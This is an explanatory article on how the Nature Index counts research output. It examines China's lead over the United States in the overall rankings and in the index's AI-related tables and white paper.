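# What the Nature Index shows about China's research output in AI and related sciences

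## How the Nature Index counts research

The Nature Index is a database of author affiliations in scientific articles. Nature Research Intelligence, a division of the publisher Springer Nature, compiles it from a selected list of reputable journals and publishes a yearly ranking of countries and institutions, now called the Research Leaders tables. China leads that ranking, with a 2025 total about twice that of the United States. However, the index's special issues on artificial intelligence ranked the United States first in both 2022 and 2024. *China is churning out AI research but ‘decoupled’ from global networks* (2024), reposted by the University of Marburg, was among the press coverage that year that named the United States the leading AI research nation. Both rankings use the same counting rules, but the AI tables include only articles found by a keyword search.

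### Choosing the journals

The index began in November 2014 with 68 natural-science journals. In a 2015 talk, *Service and Research in the IVS-CPT*, Robin Haunschild, a specialist in bibliometrics (the statistical study of publications) at a Max Planck institute in Germany, explained how the publisher chose them. Editorial staff at the Nature journals drew up a first list of working scientists. Two chairs asked for a spread of disciplines, regions and genders, then approved 68 panel members. Each member named up to ten journals in which they would like to publish their best work. A first choice earned ten points, a second choice nine, and so on.

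The publisher then checked the result by emailing a questionnaire to 100,000 scientists, of whom about 2,800 replied. The publisher told them to disregard the impact factor, which is roughly the average number of citations that a journal's recent articles receive. The panel did not work from impact factors either, according to Nantong University's *自然指数期刊及指数计算方法*, a Chinese guide to the index's journals and calculations. The replies largely matched the panel's choices, and the two chairs, John Morton of University College London and Yin-Biao Sun of King's College London, made the final decision. Research Information's *Nature Index reports growing Chinese output* gives the publisher's estimate that these 68 journals drew about 30% of all citations to natural-science journals. They made up less than 1% of the journals in the Web of Science core collection, one of the standard catalogues of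 scientific literature.

Haunschild and Bornmann (2015), in *Discussion about the new Nature Index*, were the first to criticize this procedure at length. Haunschild's talk restates their objections that the choice of 68 scientists and 68 journals was arbitrary, and that a survey response rate below 3% might mainly show that scientists saw no need for the index. Michelle Grayson and Nick Campbell, who had introduced the index in *Nature*, replied that such a response rate was not unusual. A low response rate doesn't prove bias, and the agreement between the panel and the survey suggests that scientists broadly agree on which journals are prestigious, though prestige is all that either one measured.

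The list has grown since. According to *NEWS ABOUT NATURE INDEX RANKING*, a notice from CSIC, Spain's national research council, a 2018 revision added 18 journals and dropped four, bringing the total to 82. Medical journals followed in 2023. *New Nature Index data shows China on top for natural sciences* (2023), a Springer Nature press release, describes a similar selection method, using a panel of clinical researchers and a global survey. Journalology, a newsletter on scholarly publishing, called the inclusion criteria opaque and the selection arbitrary. It objected that *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* was missing while *The Journal of Physiology*, which publishes very little clinical research, was included. In June 2026 Springer Nature added applied and social sciences, after asking more than 4,000 researchers where they would publish their most significant work.

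### What "high-quality" refers to

Springer Nature describes the index as an indicator of high-quality research output. "High-quality" here refers to the journals in which the research appears. The index doesn't count citations, so every research article in a listed journal has the same value, whether other scientists build on it for decades or never cite it.

The index gives every article it counts the same credit, which hides more when the articles in a journal differ widely. Haunschild tracked citations to the 2008 volume of *Applied Physics Letters*, one of the index's original 68 journals, until 2013. About 40% of the articles had received 80% of the citations.

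Grayson and Campbell also answered that citations take years to accumulate, so they can't be used to assess last year's papers, and that citation habits differ between disciplines, a problem that a plain count of articles avoids. For a table that appears a few months after the year it covers, a list of journals is a workable stand-in, though a contested one. In *Is the Nature Index at odds with DORA*, a letter to *Nature*, the bibliometricians Waltman and Traag (2017) asked whether the index conflicts with the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, which advises against using journal-based metrics to judge individual articles or scientists.

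The list also determines how much each field counts. In 2014, astronomy and astrophysics had about five times the presence of other fields, so the index included a weighted count that gave an astronomy article one-fifth the weight of an article in any other field. The 2018 revision reduced the imbalance by changing the list, and the number of indicators fell from three to two. AI's main outlets are largely absent from the list, so the field has little effect on a country's total.

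### Share and Count

The two surviving measures are Share and Count. Reports from before 2020 call them Fractional Count and Article Count.

Count is the simpler measure. A country gets a Count of 1 for each article with at least one author who works there, no matter how many other countries its authors work in.

Share divides the credit. Each article is worth 1 in total. The index splits that 1 equally among the authors, and splits each author's portion equally among the institutions the author lists. A country's Share for one article is therefore

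A country's Share of a paper is the average, across all authors, of the fraction of each author's affiliations that are in that country.

If a paper has ten authors, each author accounts for 0.1 of the Share. Suppose six work in China, three work in the United States, and one has posts in both countries. The tenth author's 0.1 is split equally between the two countries, so China's Share is 0.65 (0.6 + 0.05) and the United States' Share is 0.35 (0.3 + 0.05). Each country has a Count of 1.

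The two Shares add up to one paper, while the two Counts add up to two. This is the usual complaint about whole counting. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) notes that under this method the sum of all countries' publications exceeds the number of publications in the world. The same review reports a view that whole counting is closer to measuring participation in research, and fractional counting closer to measuring contribution.

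The equal split is a convention. It gives a country as much credit for a professor who designed the study as for a colleague who supplied one sample. The effect on country totals is probably modest. *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (2015) compared several ways of dividing credit across 25 countries. The differences between dividing by author, by address and by organisation were especially small. The largest gap among the fractional and first-author methods was for Scotland, whose output fell by 6% when only first authors counted.

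Switching from whole to fractional counting has a larger effect on how countries compare. *India's rank and global share in scientific research* (2020) used data from the US National Science Foundation and found that India rose from fifth place to third under fractional counting. South Korea, Russia and Brazil also gained, while Britain, France, Canada and Australia lost ground. Fractional counting lowers the standing of countries that write many of their papers with foreign co-authors. China leads the Nature Index for 2025 on both measures, but its lead over the United States is about 2 to 1 by Share and about 1.6 to 1 by Count.

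### Reading the ratio of the two

Dividing a country's Share by its Count gives the average fraction of authorship that people working there contribute to the indexed papers they take part in. A country that never worked with foreigners would score 1. For 2025 the figure is about 0.89 for China, 0.68 for the United States, 0.47 for Germany, 0.40 for the United Kingdom and 0.39 for Switzerland.

So China's indexed research is much more domestic than that of the other leading countries. But the ratio is an average, and different patterns of collaboration can produce the same number. A country scores 0.9 if every paper has one foreign author in ten, and also if four papers in five are wholly domestic and the fifth has equal numbers of domestic and foreign authors. A country's size also affects the ratio. *Field-normalized citation impact indicators* cites earlier work that found a strong negative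 correlation between a country's output and its involvement in international collaboration, presumably because a scientist in a large system has more potential partners at home. Size can't fully explain China's ratio, though, since the United States is also very large and its ratio is about 20 points lower.

### Adjusted Share

The number of articles in the listed journals changes from year to year, so a country's Share can rise simply because the journals published more. To compare years, the index uses adjusted Share. infoDOCKET (2020), a library news service, carried the explanation that went with the tables for 2019: Share values for earlier years are set to the level of the latest one. As a formula,

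adjusted Share for a year = Share for that year × (total articles in the reference year ÷ total articles in that year).

The Shares in a year add up to the number of articles the index covers. A percentage change in adjusted Share is therefore the percentage change in a country's proportion of that total.

The correction can be large. Springer Nature's press release *Nature Index shows greater emergence of Asian research institutes* (2024) put China's Share for 2023 at 23,171.84, out of 75,707 articles. A year later *Data released in this year’s independent Nature Index Research Leaders tables* (2025) gave 32,122 for 2024 and called it a 17% increase. The raw numbers differ by 39%. If the 2023 figures had stayed as first published, the gap would imply that the index grew by about 18% in a single year, to roughly 90,000 articles. (Springer Nature does revise past tables, so some of the gap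 may come from revisions.)

A country's adjusted Share can fall even as its raw Share rises. The 2025 release lists Canada, France, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States as having lost at least 7% of their adjusted Share. If the index did grow by 18%, a country with a 7% loss still earned about 10% more raw Share than the year before, but grew more slowly than the total. Simon Baker, the index's chief editor, calls the index a "zero-sum game", in which rises for some inevitably bring falls for others. This is true by definition for proportions of a total, but a falling proportion doesn't necessarily mean that a country's scientists published less.

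### Why large countries come out ahead

The index does not adjust Share for population or research spending, so a country with more scientists and more money will tend to rank higher, whatever the quality of its average laboratory. Share per person for 2025 was about twice as high in the United States as in China, and about five times as high in Switzerland.

Haunschild tested how far volume drives the ranking. He drew 68 journals at random, repeated the draw five times, averaged the article counts for 55 countries, and compared the resulting order with the Nature Index's. The rank correlation was about 0.9, where 1 would mean an identical order. Ranking countries by their total number of papers matched the index equally well. When Haunschild divided each count by the country's total output, the correlation between the real list and the random ones dropped to 0.23. The selection of journals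 therefore helps show which countries place an unusually large share of their work in prestigious titles, but the headline totals mostly reflect how much each country publishes. However, two countries at the top could easily change places despite a high correlation across 55 countries, and the data predate most of the journal list's expansion.

Institutions show the same effect. In the first edition, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a network of research institutes, stood just above Harvard University, with 2,661 articles to 2,555. Those articles made up 8% of the academy's output and 14% of Harvard's. In 2019 the index added a second ranking that divided each institution's fractional count by its total natural-science output, using Dimensions, a much larger publication database. infoDOCKET (2019) reported that the new ranking had very different leaders.

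Grayson and Campbell defended absolute numbers by comparing them with gross domestic product. The comparison is a good one, because GDP measures the size of an economy but not how well its people live. Similarly, Share as it stands shows which country produces the most research in these journals, but comparing how productive research systems are requires a denominator.

### Affiliation and nationality

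The index credits research to countries by the addresses listed on each paper and doesn't record authors' citizenship, birthplace or training. Research by a Chinese citizen working at Stanford adds to the American total, while research by a German professor in Shanghai or an American company's laboratory in Beijing adds to the Chinese total.

Because the Nature Index assigns research to countries by affiliation, a scientist who moves to China raises China's Share and lowers another country's. In Ganpatsingh's article for Springer Nature, *China's growing share in research rankings* (2025), Baker says China's effort to bring back researchers who had studied or worked in Europe and North America will naturally boost the country's output. But returnees are unlikely to account for most of China's growth. NBER's *China's Rise in Global Research* (2026) summarises a study by Abhishek Nagaraj and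 Randol Yao, who also located research by affiliation, in 44 million publications. They attribute China's rise to more researchers and higher output per researcher.

Deciding which institution an address belongs to also takes judgement. In 2024, a change in how the index tracked affiliations led some people to ask whether it treated Chinese institutions unfairly and others to suggest that it had favoured China, Zhang reported in the *South China Morning Post*. Such disputes affect universities more than countries, since China gets the same credit for an author with two employers in Beijing however the index divides that credit between them.

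### The publisher's own caveats

Springer Nature attaches a warning to each release. The version in *Nature Index expands to applied and social sciences* (2026) states that the index's metrics alone "should not be used to assess institutions or individuals", and asks readers to consider other outputs such as data, software and intellectual property. These are substantial omissions for AI. The same release invites ranked institutions to request a customised badge for their websites, reports and social media, which somewhat encourages people to use the metrics to assess institutions.

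Springer Nature produces the index and also publishes some of the journals it counts, which is a possible conflict of interest. The company says that independent researchers choose the journals and that the index's editorial content is independent of the company. Springer Nature published 17 of the original 68 journals, or 25%. By 2026 its share had fallen to 16%.

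## What China's overall lead consists of

China's lead in the Nature Index is only a few years old, and its size depends on which journals the index covered at the time. When the index started, China's Share was 37% of the US figure, according to an opinion article in Asia Times. The table compares the two countries since 2022.

| Year | Titles counted | China's Share | US Share | China ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
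| 2022 | 82 natural-science journals | 19,373 | 17,610 | 1.10 |
| 2022 | The same 82 plus 64 medical journals | about 20,660 | about 22,960 | 0.90 |
| 2024 | 145 natural-science and medical journals | 32,122 | 22,083 | 1.45 |
| 2024 | 177 journals and one conference (estimate) | about 43,100 | about 25,000 | 1.73 |
| 2025 | 177 journals and one conference | 52,735 | 26,006 | 2.03 |

The second row is the sum of figures Springer Nature published separately for natural and health sciences. The fourth row is an estimate, made by working back from the 2025 totals using the growth rates Springer Nature announced with them.

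### When China took the lead

China passed the United States in the natural sciences in 2022 and in the index as a whole in 2023. Nature Index journalists reported the natural-sciences lead in May 2023, based on an early snapshot of the 2022 data. A month later the index added medical journals, where the United States had a Share of 5,352 for 2022 and China had 1,287. Woolston (2023), in *Nature Index Annual Tables 2023*, noted that adding these journals put China back in second place for 2022.

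China came first on the combined list in 2023, with a Share of 23,172. Its lead reached about 10,000 in 2024, more than four times the gap a year earlier, according to Plackett in *Nature Index 2025 Research Leaders*.

### Where the United States still led in 2022

Even in the natural sciences, the United States led on Count in 2022, with almost 25,200 articles to China's slightly more than 23,500. American scientists contributed to more papers but made up a smaller part of the authorship on average, with a ratio of Share to Count of 0.70, compared with 0.82 for China. As a result, China led by about 1,800 on Share despite trailing by about 1,700 articles on Count.

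The United States was also far ahead in *Nature* and *Science*, the two best-known journals on the list, with a Share of 786 to China's 186. But these two journals supplied only about 4.5% of the American total and less than 1% of the Chinese one. The other 80 journals, many of them specialist titles in fields such as chemistry and physics, supplied 97% of the two countries' combined Share. China led in those journals by about 2,360, far more than its deficit of 600 in *Nature* and *Science*.

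*Nature* and *Science* also account for little of China's growth. Xin Xu, who studies higher education at the University of Oxford, told Woolston that China had deliberately targeted the top-ranked journals. Xu cited a 26% rise in China's adjusted Share in *Nature* and *Science* from 2021 to 2022 as a sign of success. That rise, to 186, is a gain of about 38 articles' worth of authorship, while China's adjusted Share across all 82 journals rose by about 3,400 in the same year. China would have overtaken the United States in 2022 even if its Share in *Nature* and *Science* had not grown.

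The United States would have led by four to one in an index of only those two journals. That doesn't make the broader list wrong, since two general journals can publish only a small fraction of the good work in any field. But a reader who takes "high-quality journals" to mean journals like *Nature* will misunderstand China's lead, which is across the broader list.

China's presence in *Nature* has grown since. Magdalena Skipper, the journal's editor-in-chief, recalled in an interview with Xinhua, China's state news agency, that papers from China were once rare in the journal. Yue and Guo (2026) reported in *World Insights* that more than 200 *Nature* papers in 2025 had a corresponding author from China. The corresponding author is the person responsible for a paper, often the head of the team. Because this figure counts papers by corresponding author, it isn't comparable with the Share of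 186 in 2022.

### The lead by subject

China's lead is largest in chemistry. In 2025 it held 53% of the world's chemistry Share, while the second-placed United States held 15%. According to an analysis in *Nature* cited by Yue and Guo, China's chemistry output had grown by nearly 350% since 2015. Chinese institutions took the top 14 places in the subject.

China also came first in the physical sciences, biological sciences, applied sciences, and Earth and environmental sciences. Its institutions took the top 31 places in applied sciences and nine of the top ten in Earth and environmental sciences. The top ten in the physical sciences was more mixed and included four European organisations.

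The United States led in health sciences and social sciences. Harvard came first in both subjects, and nine of the top ten institutions in social sciences were American. The American advantage in health sciences was more than four to one in 2022. Plackett reported that the American adjusted Share fell by 2.7% in health sciences in 2024, compared with 11.6% in chemistry.

China already led in chemistry and the physical sciences in 2021, and it took the lead in Earth and environmental sciences in 2022. The United States was still first in biology in the 2024 data, although its adjusted Share had fallen by 5.4% while China's had risen by 20.4%. China overtook it in the 2025 data.

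The change in biology should be read with some caution because Springer Nature changed how it assigns articles to subjects in between. Until 2026, it gave each article the subject of the journal that published it, so a paper on the chemistry of a cell membrane counted as biology if it appeared in a biology journal. Springer Nature now classifies each article separately and has applied the new method to earlier years too. China was gaining so fast that it would probably have taken first place in biology soon under either method. The reclassification moves articles between subjects without adding any, so it doesn't affect the overall totals.

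### How much of the 2025 lead comes from a longer list

The June 2026 expansion changed the totals. The previous list had 75 natural-science, 65 medical and 5 multidisciplinary journals. Guided by its survey of researchers, Springer Nature added 17 applied-science journals, one conference and 15 social-science journals. The index then covered about 125,000 articles for 2025.

Comparing the headline figures for 2024 and 2025 therefore exaggerates China's growth. Its Share appears to have risen by 64% in one year, from 32,122 to 52,735. After adding the new titles to its 2024 data as well, Springer Nature reported growth of 22.4% for China and 4.2% for the United States. These rates and the 2025 totals imply a 2024 Share of about 43,100 for China and 25,000 for the United States on the longer list. Fierce Biotech reported that China's contribution grew by nearly 10,000 from 2024 to 2025, which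 is consistent with this estimate.

On this estimate, the longer list added about 11,000 to China's Share and about 2,900 to that of the United States, so China gained nearly four times as much from the new titles. A year's growth added about 9,700 for China and about 1,000 for the United States. The list figures also include any routine corrections Springer Nature made to its 2024 data. The 15 social-science journals presumably helped the United States, but the applied-science titles outweighed them.

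China's lead would have kept growing without the expansion of the list. Briefly's *Can China keep up its extraordinary research growth?*, a summary of a *Nature* article, put China's Share on the old list above 38,000 for the twelve months to August 2025, on course to reach twice the American figure within two years. If the old list grew at the same rates as the longer one, China's 2025 total on it would have been about 1.7 times the American total. Roughly half of the rise in the ratio from 1.45 to 2.03 comes from the new titles, and the rest from growth.

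Applied science is a large part of research, and leaving it out had favoured countries that do less of it, so adding it doesn't mean that Springer Nature tilted the list towards China. The addition of medical journals in 2023 favoured the United States and briefly returned it to first place. Both decisions are defensible, and both moved the total by thousands. The "two to one" ratio therefore depends as much on which fields the index currently covers as on the two countries' research.

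The Japanese edition of *Nature Index expands to applied and social sciences* labels the 22.4% and 4.2% growth rates as changes in adjusted Share, which would make them changes in each country's proportion of the index. That is very hard to believe, because Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea also grew on the same measure, and proportions have to add up to 100%. For all six countries to have grown at their reported rates, the rest of the world would have had to lose more than a quarter of its proportion in a single year.

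Asia Times reads the figures as ordinary growth and notes that the index as a whole grew by 10.8%. The figures are consistent on that reading. China's proportion of the index rose by about 10%, from roughly 38% to 42%, while the American proportion fell by about 6%, from roughly 22% to 21%. American scientists published more in these journals in 2025 than in 2024, but their output grew more slowly than the index.

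It also makes 2025 look less like an acceleration. China's adjusted Share rose by 21.4% in 2022 (in natural sciences only), 13.6% in 2023 and 17.4% in 2024. A rise of about 10% in 2025 would be the smallest of the four increases, although the changes to the list make comparisons across these years rough.

### Explanations for China's growth

Springer Nature's staff mostly attribute China's lead to its investment in research. David Swinbanks, who founded the index, gave this explanation for the 2022 crossover, and Simon Baker gave it for the 2024 results.

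Others emphasise the number of researchers China has and trains. Stephen Ezell of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, told Plackett that China employs more researchers than the United States and the European Union combined. Plackett also cites a 2021 forecast by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that Chinese universities would produce about 77,000 doctorates a year in science, technology, engineering and mathematics by 2025, against about 40,000 in the United States. Asia Times goes further and calls China's rise in the index "just a math problem", since the country's yearly number of graduates in these subjects has grown almost tenfold since 2000. Zhejiang University, which overtook Harvard in the 2025 data, has more than three times as many PhD students.

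Headcount can't be the whole explanation, because Nagaraj and Yao found that output per researcher rose too. Incentives probably also matter. Chinese universities long rewarded staff for publishing in international journals. According to Asia Times, they have since moved from raw paper counts to measures such as top-cited papers, patents and contribution to the Nature Index itself. If so, part of China's rise may come from scientists sending the same work to listed journals instead of unlisted ones, which would raise the country's Share without any change in the research. Nobody seems to have measured how large this effect is.

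Since 2020 the Chinese government has encouraged scientists to publish in domestic journals, and Xu predicted in 2023 that this might slow China's rise in the index. China's smaller gains since 2022 are consistent with that prediction but don't prove that the policy caused them. Xu also forecast that no single country would dominate publications, which looks less likely now that China has about 42% of the index.

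The United States' share of papers in the top 5% of journals fell from about 58% in 1980 to about 24% in the early 2020s, according to NBER's summary of the Nagaraj and Yao study. Much of that decline came before China was a serious competitor, as other countries built up their own research.

Recent cuts to American science funding explain little of the gap so far. The 2024 data predate the second Trump administration, and many papers published in 2025 report work that began years earlier. The cuts could matter later. The White House proposed cutting the National Institutes of Health's budget by about 40% and the National Science Foundation's by 57%. Congress rejected cuts that large, but Asia Times reports that grant freezes and other executive measures have disrupted funding. Joanne Carney of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which lobbies against the cuts, told Plackett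 in 2025 that the United States had perhaps two years to turn things around.

### Doubts about what the lead means

Caroline Wagner, a science-policy researcher at Ohio State University, accepts that China has overtaken the United States on top-cited papers, and some of the evidence comes from Wagner's own research. But Wagner told Nature Index in 2023 that China still "significantly trails" other nations in its capacity to absorb and apply knowledge. Counts of journal articles can't settle this because they don't measure what happens after publication. Asia Times counters that China has moved ahead in industries such as electric vehicles, electronics and clean energy. These industries do apply knowledge, but cheap capital and manufacturing scale also help explain China's lead in them.

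Wagner is also concerned about collaboration. China's most-cited work has tended to come from partnerships with other countries, particularly the United States, and those partnerships are declining. In *China now publishes more high-quality science than any other nation*, Wagner reports that Chinese and American researchers produce better science together than either group does alone. Wagner (2025) describes Chinese research as increasingly domestic because of both policy and geopolitics, and asks whether this will slow science for everyone.

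China's Share has risen a great deal since Wagner first gave this warning, so less collaboration has not stopped its scientists from getting into listed journals. This only partly answers the warning, because a Chinese team that drops its American co-authors and still gets into the same journal raises China's Share, even if the paper is slightly worse. On the other hand, the advantage of joint papers may partly reflect selection, since the strongest scientists in both countries find foreign partners most easily. If selection accounts for most of the advantage, China has less to lose from working alone than Wagner fears.

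Wagner rejects the common view that Chinese research is mostly imitation. *What China's Leading Position in Natural Sciences Means for Global Research* (Woolston, 2023) describes a study Wagner co-wrote that measured novelty by how often papers cited journals from other disciplines. Papers with at least one author in China cited such journals more often than other papers did. The measure is indirect, and the sample includes papers that Chinese scientists wrote with foreigners, so the study doesn't isolate what Chinese teams do by themselves.

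Fraud challenges the numbers more directly. In May 2026 a former PhD student known online as Classmate Geng accused a series of prominent Chinese professors of fabricating data, and universities demoted four of them. Rao Yi, a neurobiologist and former dean at Peking University, backed the campaign and said that China has the most research fraud and the highest rate of it. Geng estimates that one in ten papers by China's distinguished scholars is fraudulent, according to Asia Times, which cites *The Economist*.

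Nobody knows whether that rate applies to papers in the Nature Index. Fraud on this scale would be a serious problem for anyone relying on the papers, but China would still lead the United States. Removing a tenth of China's 2025 Share would leave about 47,500, which is 1.8 times the American figure even with nothing deducted for American fraud.

China leads in the number of highly cited papers but might still trail the United States in the proportion of its research that reaches the highest quality. Denis Simon, who studies Chinese science at the University of North Carolina, said in 2023 that the United States stood out for the depth of its capability in every field. The subject tables for 2025 only partly support that. The United States was in the top five in all seven subjects but came first in just two.

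## What the index's AI tables found, and how Nature presented them

Artificial intelligence isn't one of the seven subjects in the Research Leaders tables. The index's editors have covered it in special supplements, published in December 2020, late 2022 and September 2024. The United States came first in the index's AI data each time. The 2024 supplement had figures up to 2023, the year China took first place in the index as a whole.

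### How a supplement finds AI papers

For each supplement, the editors search the index's database for keywords related to the topic, then rank countries and institutions on the articles they find. An article can enter the AI tables only if it appeared in a tracked journal, and until June 2026 none of those journals specialised in AI.

Three weather-forecasting models show the effect. Fudan University's *科学智能白皮书 2025* (2025), a white paper on AI in science, lists them as major advances. Google published GraphCast in *Science* and Huawei published Pangu in *Nature*, so both papers were eligible. Fudan published its own model, FuXi, in *npj Climate and Atmospheric Science*, which wasn't on the list, so that paper didn't count towards China's total in the index.

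Most of the AI papers in these journals come from scientists who apply AI to their own field. Yu and Jin (2025), in *AI for Science*, collected 20,401 AI-related articles that the index's 145 journals published from 2015 to 2024, and used a language model to classify the authors' institutions as AI, science or unclear. About 70% of the articles had no author at an AI institution. An AI institution was listed first on about 8% of recent articles, up from 3% in 2015. This method may have counted a machine-learning specialist at a medical school as a scientist, so the figures could somewhat understate the role of AI researchers. Much of the work was in the life sciences and medicine, where large, well-organised datasets exist for tasks such as predicting protein structures and identifying cell types.

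The index's website also groups articles into topics, using networks of papers that cite or closely resemble one another. Nature Index's *Frequently asked questions* warns readers not to compare these topic pages with the supplements, because the two methods define a field differently. A chemistry paper that uses a neural network could match a keyword search for AI but belong to a chemistry topic, because it mostly cites other chemistry papers. A country's AI output may therefore look different in the two places solely because the methods differ.

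### The 2020 supplement

The 2020 supplement ranked countries and institutions using two databases, and the results differed. In the index's 82 natural-science journals, the United States, Britain and Germany ranked just ahead of China, and the top institutions were Harvard, Stanford and MIT. In the Dimensions database, China ranked first and Tsinghua University in Beijing was the top institution.

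Springer Nature's press release, *Machine-generated summaries of three articles are published for the first time* (2020), opened with an experiment in automatic summarising and discussed countries only later. David Swinbanks said in the release that Western institutions dominated "the use of AI in natural science research", while China dominated the applied research in Dimensions. He described the index's AI data more exactly than most later coverage did. Dimensions isn't limited to prestigious journals, so China's lead there may partly reflect how many papers its researchers write.

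### The 2022 supplement

The 2022 supplement added robotics and covered 2015 to 2021. The totals below come from *25 negara/wilayah teratas dalam artificial intelligence (AI) dan robotics-related output* (2022), an Indonesian blog's copy of the index's country table. The 2021 figures come from *Top 20 countries/regions rising intelligence (AI) and robotics-related output* (2022), another blog's copy of a companion table. The 2015 figures are the 2021 figures minus the growth listed in that table.

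| AI and robotics | United States | China | US ÷ China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share, 2015 | 631 | 78 | 8.1 |
| Share, 2021 | 2,664 | 987 | 2.7 |
| Share, 2015–21 | 10,251 | 2,578 | 4.0 |
| Proportion of world Share, 2015–21 | 43.5% | 10.9% | |
| Articles with foreign co-authors, 2015–21 | 51.5% | 64.6% | |

Britain came third for the whole period with a Share of 1,862, and Germany fourth with 1,629. The American lead over China shrank from eight to one to less than three to one during the seven years, so the total makes China look further behind than it was by the end. Given the size of the gap in the total, "just ahead of China" in the 2020 press release probably described the order of the countries rather than the size of the American lead.

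China passed Britain and Germany in yearly output in 2017, according to RTInsights' *AI and Robotics Research Continues to Accelerate*. It still came fourth in the 2020 supplement, possibly because the supplement ranked countries by their totals over several years. RTInsights also described the American figure as more than 2,500 "journals published on Nature", but the index was counting articles in 82 journals from several publishers.

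The tables depend heavily on the search terms. The American figures imply a world total of about 23,600 articles from 82 journals in seven years, whereas Yu and Jin found fewer in 145 journals over ten years. Robotics accounts for some of the difference, but the index's keywords were probably also broader.

China's AI papers in this period were more international than American ones, the reverse of the pattern in the index as a whole. China's ratio of Share to Count was 0.62, compared with 0.74 for the United States. But China's ratio rose from about 0.59 for 2015–20 to 0.68 in 2021, so its AI research was becoming more domestic as it grew.

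### The 2024 supplement

The third supplement covered 2019 to 2023. *AI研究增长最快的10家机构有6家来自中国* (张, 2024), an article in the Beijing newspaper *Guangming Daily*, reported that the American Share nearly doubled over those years and China's rose more than fivefold, but that the United States was still first in 2023.

At these rates, the American lead would have shrunk from 2.7 to 1 in 2021 to about 1.7 to 1 by 2023, and closed around 2025. This estimate is rough because it combines two supplements that covered different topics and probably used different keywords. Still, the 2024 supplement is weak evidence about which country would lead such a table now.

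Reports disagree about third place. 张 puts Germany third, Britain fourth and France fifth, while the *South China Morning Post* puts Britain fourth and Germany fifth without naming the country in third. 张's order is more likely to be right for 2023 because it accounts for all five places. Germany was only 6% behind Britain in 2021 and growing slightly faster, so it could easily have moved ahead by 2023.

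Reports also differ on which journals the supplement used. DailyAI's *The 2024 Nature Index reveals how AI is transforming every aspect* (2024) gives the older list of 82 natural-science journals, while 张 also mentions health-science journals. The difference matters because counting medical journals favours the United States.

Six of the ten leading "rising institutions" were Chinese, and both newspapers put this near the top of their reports. In the headline, 张 calls them the fastest-growing institutions. But the index's rising tables rank by the amount of Share gained rather than growth rate, which favours institutions that are already large. In the 2022 version, the United States ranked first among countries, ahead of China, even though its growth was 322% and China's was 1,174%. The ten leading institutions in 2024 included the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Harvard, two of the largest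 research institutions in the world.

Companies contributed very little to the tables. American firms' AI Share rose from 51.8 in 2019 to 106.5 in 2023, but that was only 3.8% of the American total, DailyAI reported. The American lead in the supplements comes almost entirely from universities, hospitals and public laboratories. Holger Hoos, an AI researcher at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, says that the best AI research is increasingly done at a small number of mostly American companies. If Hoos is right, the index misses much of the work behind the American reputation in AI, since companies present a lot of it at conferences or keep it private.

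### Why China could lead the index but trail in AI

AI papers made up a much larger part of American output in these journals than of Chinese output. The American AI and robotics Share for 2021 equaled about 15% of the country's natural-science Share for 2022, compared with about 5% for China. China led the whole index mainly through chemistry and the physical sciences, where most papers did not involve AI.

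Fudan University's white paper, which counts AI papers in a much wider range of publications than the index does, shows how differently the two countries use AI. In 2024, the life sciences accounted for 20.6% of American AI papers but 6.2% of Chinese ones, while engineering accounted for 24.8% of American papers and 38.9% of Chinese ones. Because China published more than three times as many AI papers overall, these percentages imply that the two countries published about the same number in the life sciences, roughly 17,000 to 18,000 each, and that China published about five times as many in engineering.

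Before 2026, the index covered the life sciences thoroughly but had no applied-science category, so its journals suited American AI research better than Chinese research. The applied-science journals added in June 2026 should help China in any future AI table.

The mix of subjects probably explains only part of the large American lead in the index. If the two countries write similar numbers of life-science AI papers, American scientists must also be placing more of theirs in the listed journals. The tables can't show whether those papers were better or American laboratories had an advantage in getting work into well-known journals.

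### Was Chinese AI research "decoupled"?

Besides China's growth, the *South China Morning Post* emphasised its weak links with other countries. It reported that Chinese AI research was relatively "decoupled" from international networks centred on the United States, and that Britain and Germany had stronger international ties despite producing less. Caroline Wagner told the newspaper that politics was unlikely to be the main cause, since no formal bans on collaboration existed. (Wagner gave policy and geopolitics more weight when writing about Chinese research in general in 2025.)

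The white paper's figures partly support the description. Chinese and American researchers wrote about 6,200 AI papers together in 2015 and 12,200 in 2024, still more than any other pair of countries. But China's total output grew much faster, so these joint papers fell from about 10% of its AI papers to 4.5%. Digital Science's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025), based on Dimensions, calls China the Western world's leading collaborator on AI. China publishes so many AI papers that it can be the largest partner of many other countries while writing most of its papers without foreign coauthors.

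Most of the change in proportion came from Chinese teams publishing more by themselves, whereas "decoupled" suggests that existing links have broken. But the number of joint papers with the United States also fell after peaking in 2020, while China's collaboration with the European Union grew from about 2,200 papers in 2015 to 9,800 in 2024.

### The 2025 white paper

Fudan University published the white paper in May 2025 with the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science and Nature Research Intelligence, which compiles the index. Springer Nature staff worked on the data. The white paper counts 954,500 AI papers worldwide in 2024, three times as many as in 2015. China published 273,900, or 28.7%. The United States published 85,700, barely more than India. China passed the European Union in 2018 and by 2022 was publishing more than the European Union and the United States combined.

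The United States was still slightly ahead on citations to papers in top journals, with 42.9% of the world total for 2024 compared with China's 40.2%. The white paper presents this as a continuing American advantage in quality, alongside Chinese leadership in applied innovation.

The percentages cover only citations to AI papers in Nature Index journals, the same restriction that shaped the supplements. A heavily cited paper on a new way of training language models would therefore normally not count. The citing papers don't seem to be limited to those journals.

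The year seems to be when the cited papers were published. The white paper warns that its totals fall after 2020 because newer papers have had less time to collect citations. Papers from 2024 had been out for less than a year and a half when the white paper was published. It says this hardly affects comparisons between countries, which is reasonable if citations build up at the same pace everywhere. But a country whose AI community is growing quickly may do better on early citations, because its researchers cite one another's latest work. The counts for 2020 have had longer to settle, and the American count of 302,800 citations was about twice the Chinese count of 144,800. China has clearly gained since then, but a gap of under three percentage points in such recent data is too small to show which country was ahead.

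The two percentages also leave only 17% for all other countries combined, even though the European Union was ahead of China on this measure until 2021. A paper with authors in several countries probably counts in full for each of them, so the American and Chinese figures would overlap.

The white paper separately counts how often patents, policy documents and clinical trials cite AI papers. China passed the European Union on this measure in 2016 and the United States in 2019, and had 41.6% of these citations for 2024. The 2024 figure is even less settled, since research usually takes years to be cited in a patent or a clinical trial.

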